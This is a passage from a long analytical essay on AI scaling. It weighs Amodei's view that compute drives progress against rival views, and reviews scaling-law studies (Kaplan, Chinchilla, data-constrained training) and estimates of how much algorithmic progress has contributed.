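Sutton is the most awkward case on this side, since Amodei cites his essay in support of his own view. In a 2026 conversation with Amodei, Patel described Sutton as very sceptical of large language models and paraphrased his objection, though he wasn't sure Sutton would accept the paraphrase. In Patel's version, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, plus specially built practice environments, to learn how to use Excel or a web browser. Patel's paraphrase concludes that having to build in these skills suggests that a basic learning algorithm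 is missing and that developers are scaling the wrong thing.

Sutton may not have changed his mind. He ends the 2019 essay by asking for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on a huge library of human writing fits the second description fairly well. On this reading, language models repeat the old mistake of building in human knowledge, at a larger scale and as text instead of rules. Amodei could answer that nobody chose which facts to build in, and that learning from text is still learning. Both readings of the essay are reasonable, because Sutton never said whether data written by people count as built-in knowledge.

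Brooks made a related point in 2019. People may need only a handful of examples where a network needs up to billions, "so something is missing". Amodei accepts that this is a puzzle. In 2023 he allowed that there might be "some missing factor" and compared the puzzle to the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to find the motion of the Earth through the ether that 19th-century physics predicted. The comparison is risky for him because physicists needed a new theory, relativity, to make sense of that result. In both interviews he says the puzzle probably doesn't matter, since models keep improving anyway. He also told Patel in 2026 that the practice environments, like pretraining, are meant to give the model enough variety to generalize, not to teach it every skill one by one.

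Sutskever has moved in the same direction as Sutton, though perhaps not as far. *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him telling Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling and that the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery". *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes him as saying that researchers need to return to "the age of research". His view has changed less than these quotes suggest, because in his July 2017 email he already thought that several key ideas were missing and that large computers would help people find them. He also didn't reject scale, telling Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

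The essay that quotes Sutskever's remarks to Reuters says it is premature to declare model scaling dead, and notes that much of the industry had turned to using more compute when a model answers a question. That was a new way to use compute, and it may also count as the kind of discovery Sutskever wanted, depending on how one defines a method.

### Whether the first view can fail

The main weakness of Amodei's position is that he can explain any new method's success by saying it removed an obstacle, and any stall in scaling by saying an obstacle remains. Patel hinted at this problem in 2023 when he asked whether Amodei was hiding the Transformer's contribution "behind the label of scaling". Amodei made the problem worse by answering that you don't understand the compute is being blocked "until you need to free it up". People can't use an obstacle to predict progress if they recognise it only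 after removing it.

His explanations for a possible failure are just as flexible. When Patel asked what he would conclude if progress stopped short of human intelligence, Amodei mentioned too little data, too little compute, the wrong architecture and a flaw in next-word prediction as an objective. All four were on the list he gave later in the same interview, if architecture falls under symmetries, so any failure could be blamed on a missing ingredient.

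Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, find a related problem after dividing the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that error falls as a power law in compute, which an experiment can refute. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge as error falls. They argue that no experiment can refute the strong version, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. Amodei says that specific abilities are hard to predict, so he could accept much of this argument, but it would still be unclear what he means by an obstacle.

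The scaling law from the first section, L = E + A/C^γ, helps make the idea precise. A new method can change this curve in three ways.

A new method can act as a constant compute multiplier. If it makes every operation worth k old ones, the loss becomes E + A/(kC)^γ. The exponent stays the same and A is divided by k^γ, so the removable loss shrinks by the same proportion at every compute budget.

A method can also make the slope steeper by raising γ to γ′. The compute multiplier then grows with the budget, in proportion to C^(γ′/γ − 1). In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A design that activates only part of a network for each token might be worth 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. If the multiplier follows a power law between those points, the exponent rises by only 11%,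 from Kaplan and colleagues' 0.05 to about 0.056.

A new method can also remove a plateau. Suppose the old method leaves an extra loss P that no amount of compute will remove, so its curve is E + P + A/C^γ. A method that eliminates P can reach losses that the old method never could, so past a certain budget its compute multiplier is infinite.

The table gives the compute multiplier for an example of each view. The first row assumes a constant multiplier of 4 and the second extends Davidson's numbers. The third assumes γ = 0.05, a removable loss of 1 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and a plateau of 0.05.

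| Effect of the method | At 10²⁰ FLOP | At 10²⁵ FLOP | At 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Steeper slope | 1.1 | 4 | 14.5 |
| Plateau removed | 2.8 | 6.4 | 31 |

Only the removal of a plateau clearly fits Amodei's picture of blocked compute. With a constant multiplier, the model was already improving at the normal rate, and the method reduced the compute needed. People usually call that a clever improvement, and calling it the removal of an obstacle would make the phrase meaningless.

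A steeper slope is a borderline case that both sides can claim. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that methods whose benefits grow with scale account for most of the efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade. The group suggests that growing compute may therefore drive what looks like progress in algorithms. But the finding also means that the compute would have achieved less without those methods. In Davidson's example, a developer with the old design would need 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 10²⁵ FLOP run with the new one. The gain depends on both the method and the amount of compute, so there is no natural way to divide the credit.

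Methods of this kind also support Sutskever's 2017 claim that finding the right ideas takes hardware. If Davidson's curve holds at smaller scales, the design has a multiplier of about 0.66 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A university team testing it at that scale would find that it wasted a third of the compute, and would probably drop it.

Amodei has described all three effects without separating them. He told Patel that with an LSTM "the slope would be different", though it might still reach the same point. The numerical problems he mentioned to Fridman, which needed the right "unblocker", amount to a plateau. He also spoke to Fridman of "shifting the curve" by making training more efficient, which sounds like a multiplier. His hypothesis would be clearer and easier to test if he said which of these he counts as removing an obstacle.

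The distinction is hard to apply in practice. Researchers can't tell the effects apart by comparing methods at a single scale. For example, the Deep Speech 2 team's gain from redesigning its network at a fixed size could have come from any of them. Even a wide range of scales may not be enough, because in the table, removing the plateau looks much like steepening the slope, and its multiplier does not become infinite until about 10⁴⁶ FLOP, far beyond any possible training run. Fitting a curve to the old method alone gives only the sum E + P, and Henighan and colleagues could not reliably estimate even this constant for language.

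### What would count against each view

The first view's claim that cleverness matters little would be wrong if constant multipliers from many separate methods, multiplied together, contributed about as much to progress as the growth in compute. Amodei could still keep his list of ingredients, since compute and data would still matter.

A halt in progress would count against Amodei's view only if he had ruled out the usual excuses beforehand. He came fairly close in 2023, when he said he would be very surprised if progress stopped for a reason other than the architecture. But if a much bigger model were no better, and every architecture had failed to help, he would blame next-word prediction. In 2026 he made a claim that is easier to disprove, that RL shows the same steady gains as pretraining across a wide variety of tasks. If those gains ended while the data were broad, the rewards sound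 and the numerics stable, nothing on his list would explain why.

The best evidence against the second view would be LSTMs or early Transformers that came close to today's models when trained with today's data and compute. Hooker's improvements would then look helpful but not necessary. A full-sized test would be extremely expensive, but a team could compare old and new methods over a series of smaller compute budgets, though methods can behave differently at larger ones. Her view would also be weaker if newer small models lost most of their advantage once the older designs had the same data and training length. Evidence that the right methods reliably turn up soon after the hardware for testing them would make compute the better predictor of progress, though methods would still matter.

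People who hold the third view need to name the missing component in advance and say what a system cannot do without it. If models then learn to do that thing through more of the usual training, the component wasn't necessary. Several earlier claims that language models could never do certain things have turned out to be wrong in this way. Progress has been quick since Sutskever spoke of returning to research, which makes it hard to believe that the current approach was nearly exhausted. This progress is weaker evidence against Sutton's view, because a system that learns inefficiently can still become very capable with enough data and compute.

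## Compute, data and training length: how each limits the others

Researchers on all sides accept that more compute and more data lower the loss. They also mostly agree that the inputs depend on one another, which Amodei compares to a chemical reaction that stops when one ingredient runs out. This dependence is the easiest part of his hypothesis to test, since several teams have measured how much data a model of a given size needs.

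### Three studies of scale

In December 2017, researchers at Baidu, Amodei's former employer, published an early set of measurements in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on subsets of the usual training data, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model size for each subset. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

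As training data grew, error fell as a power law in all four areas, but at very different rates. Ten times the data halved the error in speech recognition but cut the loss of word-level language models by only 14%. The best model size also grew more slowly than the data. With ten times the text, a simple language model needed about five times the parameters.

When the team kept a speech model's size fixed, adding more training data eventually stopped improving it. A model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. If this limit keeps growing roughly in proportion to model size, Deep Speech 2's network of 68 million parameters would have levelled off between 7,000 and 10,000 hours. Amodei's team trained it on up to 12,000 hours, so it may have been too small for the largest dataset.

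Hestness and colleagues found that better designs reduced the error by a constant factor without changing the exponent. For example, switching from SGD to Adam lowered the loss of character-level language models by about 5%. Because the exponent is so small, matching that gain with data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data. Even so, the team considered bigger datasets and more computation a safer bet than new architectures, which they said often depend on "unreliable epiphany". Amodei was thinking along similar lines in 2017.

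Kaplan and colleagues studied these limits using Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of text. They found a separate power law for model size, data and compute, each of which held only when the other two were not in short supply. They also found that as a developer's compute budget C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

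*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the team's own exponents. Ten times the data lowers the loss by 20%, and ten times the parameters by only 16%. But those figures describe models that train until they stop improving. With a fixed compute budget, it is more efficient to stop much earlier, because the loss due to too little training falls quickly at first and larger models learn more from each token.

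The advice was influential. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Google's AI lab DeepMind used the same number of tokens for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia trained MT-NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, on only 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded that all of these models were too big for the compute used to train them. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, varied the model size at fixed compute to find the best one, and fitted a formula to all the results. The three methods found that the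 best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively. Parameters and training tokens should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and saw more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. This is only one pair of large models, but the result is hard to explain if Gopher had the right ratio of parameters to training data. Since Chinchilla needed no extra compute, its ratio can also count as a better method.

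### Why the two recipes disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which is the step size in gradient descent. Developers usually shrink the steps towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule meant for very long runs, so the steps hardly shrank in their shorter runs.

This explanation was reasonable but mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the earlier result and then made corrections one at a time. The table shows how the exponent for model size changed on one of their two datasets.

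| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.84 |
| Also counts the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortens the warmup for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Also shrinks the steps to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Tunes step size, batch size and optimizer for each model instead of shrinking the steps | 0.50 |

(The original exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size brought it down to 0.73, so the first row is a fair reproduction.)

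The compute count left out the last layer, which turns a network's output into token probabilities. This understated the biggest models' compute by about 10% and the smallest models' by about 90%. The warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the steps gradually grow to full size, lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was longer than some of the small models should have trained in total. They needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, which made data seem to matter less as models grew.

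*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reaches a similar conclusion by starting instead from the Chinchilla formula. It simulates models as small as those in the 2020 study and leaves out the embedding parameters. The exponent then comes out close to 0.73, even though the underlying formula is unchanged.

None of these corrections was a deep idea, but they determined whether a company with Gopher's compute budget should train a model with 280 billion parameters or 70 billion. Amodei's list names the right ingredients without their proportions, and "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", on which he was last author, got the proportions wrong. He could fairly reply that the list is only meant to cover what matters. Still, a developer who followed it in 2021 could have wasted a lot of compute, and would have needed careful experiments rather than a bigger budget to discover the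 waste.

### A formula for model size and data

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted splits the loss into three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the three terms of the Chinchilla loss formula as what no model could learn, what the model was too small to learn, and what it couldn't learn because the data were too limited. The formula's published constants were faulty. They implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla team's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself.

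Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the reason. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had made things worse. Their version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

which agrees with the figure of 20 tokens per parameter.

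The earlier example of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens is close to the best split of its compute budget under this formula. The table shows the effect of increasing the number of parameters, the number of tokens, or both.

| Case | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 |
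| Ten times the data | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.328 |
| Ten times both | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | Unlimited | 0 | 0.356 | 2.173 |

An infinitely large model trained on 20 billion tokens would do worse than a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. This supports Amodei's claim that an ingredient in short supply sets a limit. The balance between parameters and data also matters well before that limit. Splitting ten times the compute equally between them, with 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data, gives a loss of 2.290, which is lower than the loss from spending it all on either one.

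But a shortage of one ingredient slows a model's improvement gradually, whereas a chemical reaction stops when a reagent runs out. On fixed data, the first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 0.197, the second by 0.088 and the third by 0.040. The ingredients can also partly replace each other, unlike reagents. The base model could match the model with ten times its parameters by training on 181 billion tokens instead of 20 billion.

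The last row is the least reliable. In *Skaling*, a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the formula works well in the middle of its range but is off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. A 3% error here would be about 0.07, which is larger than the difference between the last two rows. The team improved the predictions by letting size and data interact, since increasing both together helps more than the sum of the separate gains. This is a point in favour of Amodei's comparison. Their formula still has a floor on loss when data are fixed, but for the largest budgets its best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ from the original formula's by as much as a factor of 100. The figure of 20 is therefore only a rough guide for models like Chinchilla.

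### Old tokens and new ones

Amodei's 2026 list has separate items for the quantity of data and the length of training. These are the same number unless the model trains on some text more than once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) expresses the total number of training tokens as the number of unique tokens multiplied by the number of passes, or epochs. A repeated token takes as much compute as a new one, but the model learns less from it.

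Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much less models gain from repeated data than from new data. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes through their data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass through 178 billion different tokens.

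They summarised the results in a formula for effective data. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the training is worth

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

new tokens, where R\* is about 15. Four passes over 20 billion tokens are worth 74 billion new ones, and 16 passes are worth 210 billion. No number of passes is worth more than 320 billion. Longer training can therefore make up for missing data to a considerable extent, but only up to a ceiling.

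The formula underestimates the loss after many passes, when the loss of some models rose again. These models were overfitting, which means memorising their training text at the expense of predicting anything else. The popular rule that four passes do no harm may also be too broad. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) estimates that it holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with roughly Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, and that larger or longer-trained models should repeat their data less. This estimate extrapolates from models with at most 600 million parameters.

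In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) examined the extreme case in which compute is unlimited and data are fixed, here at 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they chose the best number of passes over the data for each. Increasing one ingredient without the others can therefore make performance worse, not just stop it from improving.

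They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling the parameters towards zero. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Bigger models then always did better, and the projected loss for a model of unlimited size was 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the projected limit to 3.17. The standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match this. These limits are projections, but combining five actual models did as well as the standard recipe would with nearly four times the data.

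This result poses a problem for the claim that methods matter little. Unlimited compute was useless under the old recipe, and two changes of method made it useful. Amodei would presumably call this unblocking, and both techniques are old and simple. But they also got more out of the data than had seemed possible, so how much a model can learn from a fixed dataset depends on the method.

However, a fivefold saving in data would cover only about two and a half years of growth. Kim and colleagues put annual growth at fourfold for pretraining compute and 3% for web text. Under Chinchilla's proportions, four times the compute requires twice the data. This estimate assumes the methods work as well on trillions of tokens as on 1.6 billion, the most the team tried.

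Forecasts of a data shortage have a poor record so far. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues cited an estimate that high-quality English text would run out by 2024 if models kept growing and followed the Chinchilla scaling laws. In late 2024 Amodei told Fridman that running out of data was possible but that he would bet against it, and in 2026 he told Patel that pretraining was still giving gains. High-quality text may have run short as estimated without stopping progress, since developers can repeat data, generate more of it or put compute into RL.

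### Small models that train for a long time

Many developers now deliberately exceed Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters. Kim and colleagues describe models trained on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times that ratio. They do this because Chinchilla's recipe minimises only the cost of training. A company also pays every time somebody uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

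The formula shows how this can save compute overall. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens reaches a loss of 2.240. Training to that loss takes the least compute with 4.2 billion parameters and 89 billion tokens, less than a fifth of what the smaller model needs. But once trained, the smaller model uses about 2 billion operations for each token it processes, and the larger one 8.4 billion. After about 1.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model has used less compute in total, including training. The exact figure is uncertain because the formula is less reliable at such extreme ratios of tokens to parameters, but a popular model can easily process that much text.

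This practice may help explain why Amodei's 2026 list has training length in place of model size. "How long you train for" is a more natural item now than when companies competed to build the largest model.

### Quality and breadth

The formulas above treat all new tokens as equal, but Amodei's list also includes the breadth of the data. As evidence that breadth matters, he cites the move from GPT-1, trained on narrow literary text that he remembers as fan fiction, to GPT-2, trained on web pages. He told Patel that GPT-2 could do things it had never seen. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it continued the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression.

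The story is plausible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of broader data, because GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1 and trained on far more text. Kaplan and colleagues offer some support. They trained models only on an extended version of GPT-2's web pages and tested them on books, Wikipedia and unfiltered web text. As the loss on the training pages fell, the loss on all of these fell too, and the gap stayed small and nearly constant. But they trained no models on narrow text for comparison.

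GPT-2's training data were selected as well as broad. OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to filter web pages, taking only those whose Reddit links had at least three karma (net votes), as a sign that people had found them interesting or useful.

Muennighoff and colleagues ran a more controlled test of selection. They kept the model at 4.2 billion parameters and the training at 84 billion tokens, changed only the data, and scored the results on 19 language tasks. One filter used a small model trained on Wikipedia and kept the quarter of the documents that this model predicted best. It improved the scores, even though it left only 44 billion tokens, which had to be repeated nearly twice in training. Another filter, which removed documents that shared long passages, didn't help. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code didn't lower the average score, and it raised scores sharply on two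 of the tasks.

The team compared models by their performance on tasks because they could not fairly compare the losses of models trained on different text. A dataset is therefore good or bad only for a particular purpose. Text that is excellent for teaching a model mathematics may be poor for teaching it how people write on forums. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that better data call for fewer tokens per parameter.

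This makes it doubtful that quality is an ingredient in the same sense as compute. A finished dataset is an input in that anyone can train on it and measure the benefit, but the same web pages can yield good or bad data depending on the filter. Two sensible filters gave different results in the test above, and only an experiment could show which one worked. Filtering takes little compute compared with training, so most of the gain comes from choosing the filter well. A filter based on Wikipedia is hardly a brilliant idea, as Amodei could point out, but many such choices add up, as Hooker argues. Listing quality as an ingredient makes Amodei's hypothesis more accurate but weakens its claim that cleverness doesn't matter very much.

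Developers can also use compute to produce synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it write more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. Without any additional real data, the new model matched the limit of 3.43 that they had projected for an unlimited model, while the best single model of its size trained without generated text had reached 3.57. Amodei expected developers to get around a data shortage in roughly this way, and cited AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go only by playing against itself. However, Go has rules that determine who won, and most text does not. Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that compute can replace some missing data even without such rules, but only at a very small scale.

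## How much progress has come from better methods

Chinchilla beat Gopher on the same compute budget, and the method behind it is one of many changes since 2012 that have made training more efficient. Amodei's claim that cleverness doesn't matter very much implies that all these changes together add little to what more compute would have achieved anyway. Several teams have estimated the total gain in efficiency. Their estimates range from less than 2-fold a year to about 60-fold, and they differ largely because the teams count different things.

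### Effective compute

A new method's compute multiplier is the compute that the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute that the new one needs. If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the multiplier is 4. A model's effective compute is its actual compute times this multiplier, which is the amount the old method would have needed to match the model's performance.

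Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small error in comparing two methods' losses causes a large error in the estimated compute multiplier. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss by 1% takes 22% more compute. A team that lowers the new method's loss by 1% just by tuning it a little more carefully than the old one will therefore overstate the multiplier by 22%.

If methods improve 3-fold a year and compute grows 4-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Since the two factors multiply, researchers usually compare their logarithms. Log 3 divided by log 12 is 0.44, so methods account for 44% of the growth and compute for 56%. After five years, methods have contributed a factor of 243 and compute a factor of 1,024, but the shares are the same.

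This split works only if a method's multiplier is the same at every scale. Suppose the field made a single invention long ago, and its multiplier grows with compute as C^0.79. Each year compute grows 4-fold, so the multiplier grows by a factor of 4^0.79, or 3. An observer would again measure 12-fold growth and credit 44% of it to improving methods, although nobody had invented anything new in years. If compute stopped growing, the apparent progress in methods would stop too.

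*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, once compute is the limit, a new algorithm, however good, adds nothing until someone builds more data centers.

### Estimates from past models

Hernandez and Brown (2020) studied image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. AlexNet, the network that started the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012, put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images in the ImageNet collection. Hernandez and Brown retrained later designs and counted the operations each one took to match that score. By 2019, the EfficientNet network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as many operations per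 pass. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.7-fold a year. Chips following Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

The 44-fold gain depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet barely improved in the last third of its training, and if its developers had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, the gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that lowers the learning rate during training often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

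Hernandez and Brown still think they underestimated progress, because their method only counts gains made after someone first reaches a given score. For example, they suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level in Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, but measuring progress from AlphaGo onward leaves out that gain.

They also estimate growth in effective compute, which combines increases in computing power with gains in efficiency. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to an analysis Hernandez wrote with Amodei, and image recognition became 25 times more efficient over those years. Multiplied together, these give a 7.5-million-fold increase, of which methods contribute 20% on a log scale. If the estimate misses another 100-fold gain from first achievements such as AlexNet, which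 the pair consider possible, the share from methods rises to 38%.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead of retraining old designs. They collected the sizes, training data and scores on three standard sets of text for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula, modified so that a model's parameters and data counted for more the later it was published. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the period. Compute grew about ten-million-fold, which again puts the share of progress from better methods at 38%.

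Using the date to represent the quality of methods is risky because it assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any one time. The laboratories with the most compute may also have the best methods. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's review of the debate.

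The data also can't show whether the gains from better methods depend on scale. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of their formula. In the version they chose, better methods acted as constant multipliers at every scale, but the versions in which better methods changed the scaling exponents predicted held-out results nearly as well.

Both teams count a better balance between model size and data as an improvement in method. Two years before Chinchilla, Hernandez and Brown found that shrinking the ResNet-50 network cut the compute needed to match AlexNet's score by a factor of 2.1. Ho and colleagues estimated that Chinchilla's proportions reduced compute 2- to 4-fold for the largest models of the time.

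### Removing innovations one at a time

The most informative study is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), MIT FutureTech's work on gains that grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues took a small modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time, such as normalization, the optimizer or the way the network represents word order, with an older version. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

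Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer, gives a predicted gain of 21.7-fold, but when the team made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Some innovations evidently fix the same problem, so multiplying published gains overstates the total. Even after adding generous estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), the team estimated a total gain of only about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' total was almost 300 times larger.

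Gundlach's team then trained each type of model at a range of sizes to see whether scale could explain the difference. Undoing the main improvements made to Transformers since 2017 left the slope of the loss curve almost unchanged, so those improvements multiply efficiency by about the same amount at every scale. The choice of optimizer seemed to have the same kind of effect. But the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew as loss fell, from 7.9 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one.

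Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the constant multipliers together | 2.6× | 12% |

Better data or many small innovations might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap between this figure and Ho and colleagues' 22,000. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from methods may be only 20-fold, less than chips improved in ten years. A university group with a small budget has therefore benefited far less from new methods than a large company has.

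These results support Amodei against the objection that many small improvements together rival the growth in compute. The constant multipliers give only a 2.6-fold gain in total, while compute grew ten-million-fold. Better activation functions, for example, changed little. But the results also count against the claim that new methods hardly matter. One or two ideas made an enormous difference, including a factor of 352 from the Transformer, and they became more valuable as compute grew.

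The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. Methods improve by 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but not at all when they are compared with ordinary Transformers, because their efficiency advantage stays at a factor of 2. Both figures are correct, but neither can be used to predict how much a developer will gain from next year's ideas.

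The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while hardly anyone has done this for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The team found that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller. The size of the total gain is less certain. Epoch AI, apparently working from an earlier version, puts it at over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, about three times what extending the newer figures would give. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates the evidence for scale dependence by calling it conclusive.

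### Better data

Most of the algorithmic progress these studies measure may come from better training text. Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he thinks that real algorithmic advances, including those that made RL work, have recently begun to contribute more. Epoch AI finds the argument fairly persuasive. Developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

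In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest design to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. They describe the data gains as 3.24 times larger, but that figure divides one multiplier by the other. On a log scale, data accounted for 66% of the combined gain.

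The gains overlapped here too. Using the newest design and the newest text together gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold in total, less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold.

The experiment may overstate the value of data. The 2025 collection uses filters that select text likely to improve a model's performance, and the benchmarks are mainly multiple-choice questions in English. A collection that included patents, legal opinions and computer code did much worse than GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages, probably because the benchmarks don't test those kinds of text. Patel and Han add that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything.

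They also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training stable and fitting it onto huge clusters. This is very close to Amodei's idea of freeing the compute. Their experiment could not measure these gains, because at 10¹⁹ FLOP there are few obstacles to using the compute.

If two-thirds of the progress credited to methods came from data, then more of that progress came from the ingredients Amodei named, although choosing good data is itself partly a question of method. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, observed that automated researchers could do much of the work of choosing data by training models on different data and comparing the results.

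### Amodei's own figure

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei himself guessed that efficiency was improving "maybe ~4x/year". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this figure alongside two estimates of about 3x a year, one from Ho and colleagues and the other from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which starts from the falling price of running open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. The three estimates are close, although they measure rather different things.

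Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch study that combines many benchmarks into one scale, has a main estimate of 6-fold a year. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, based on the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability.

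| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
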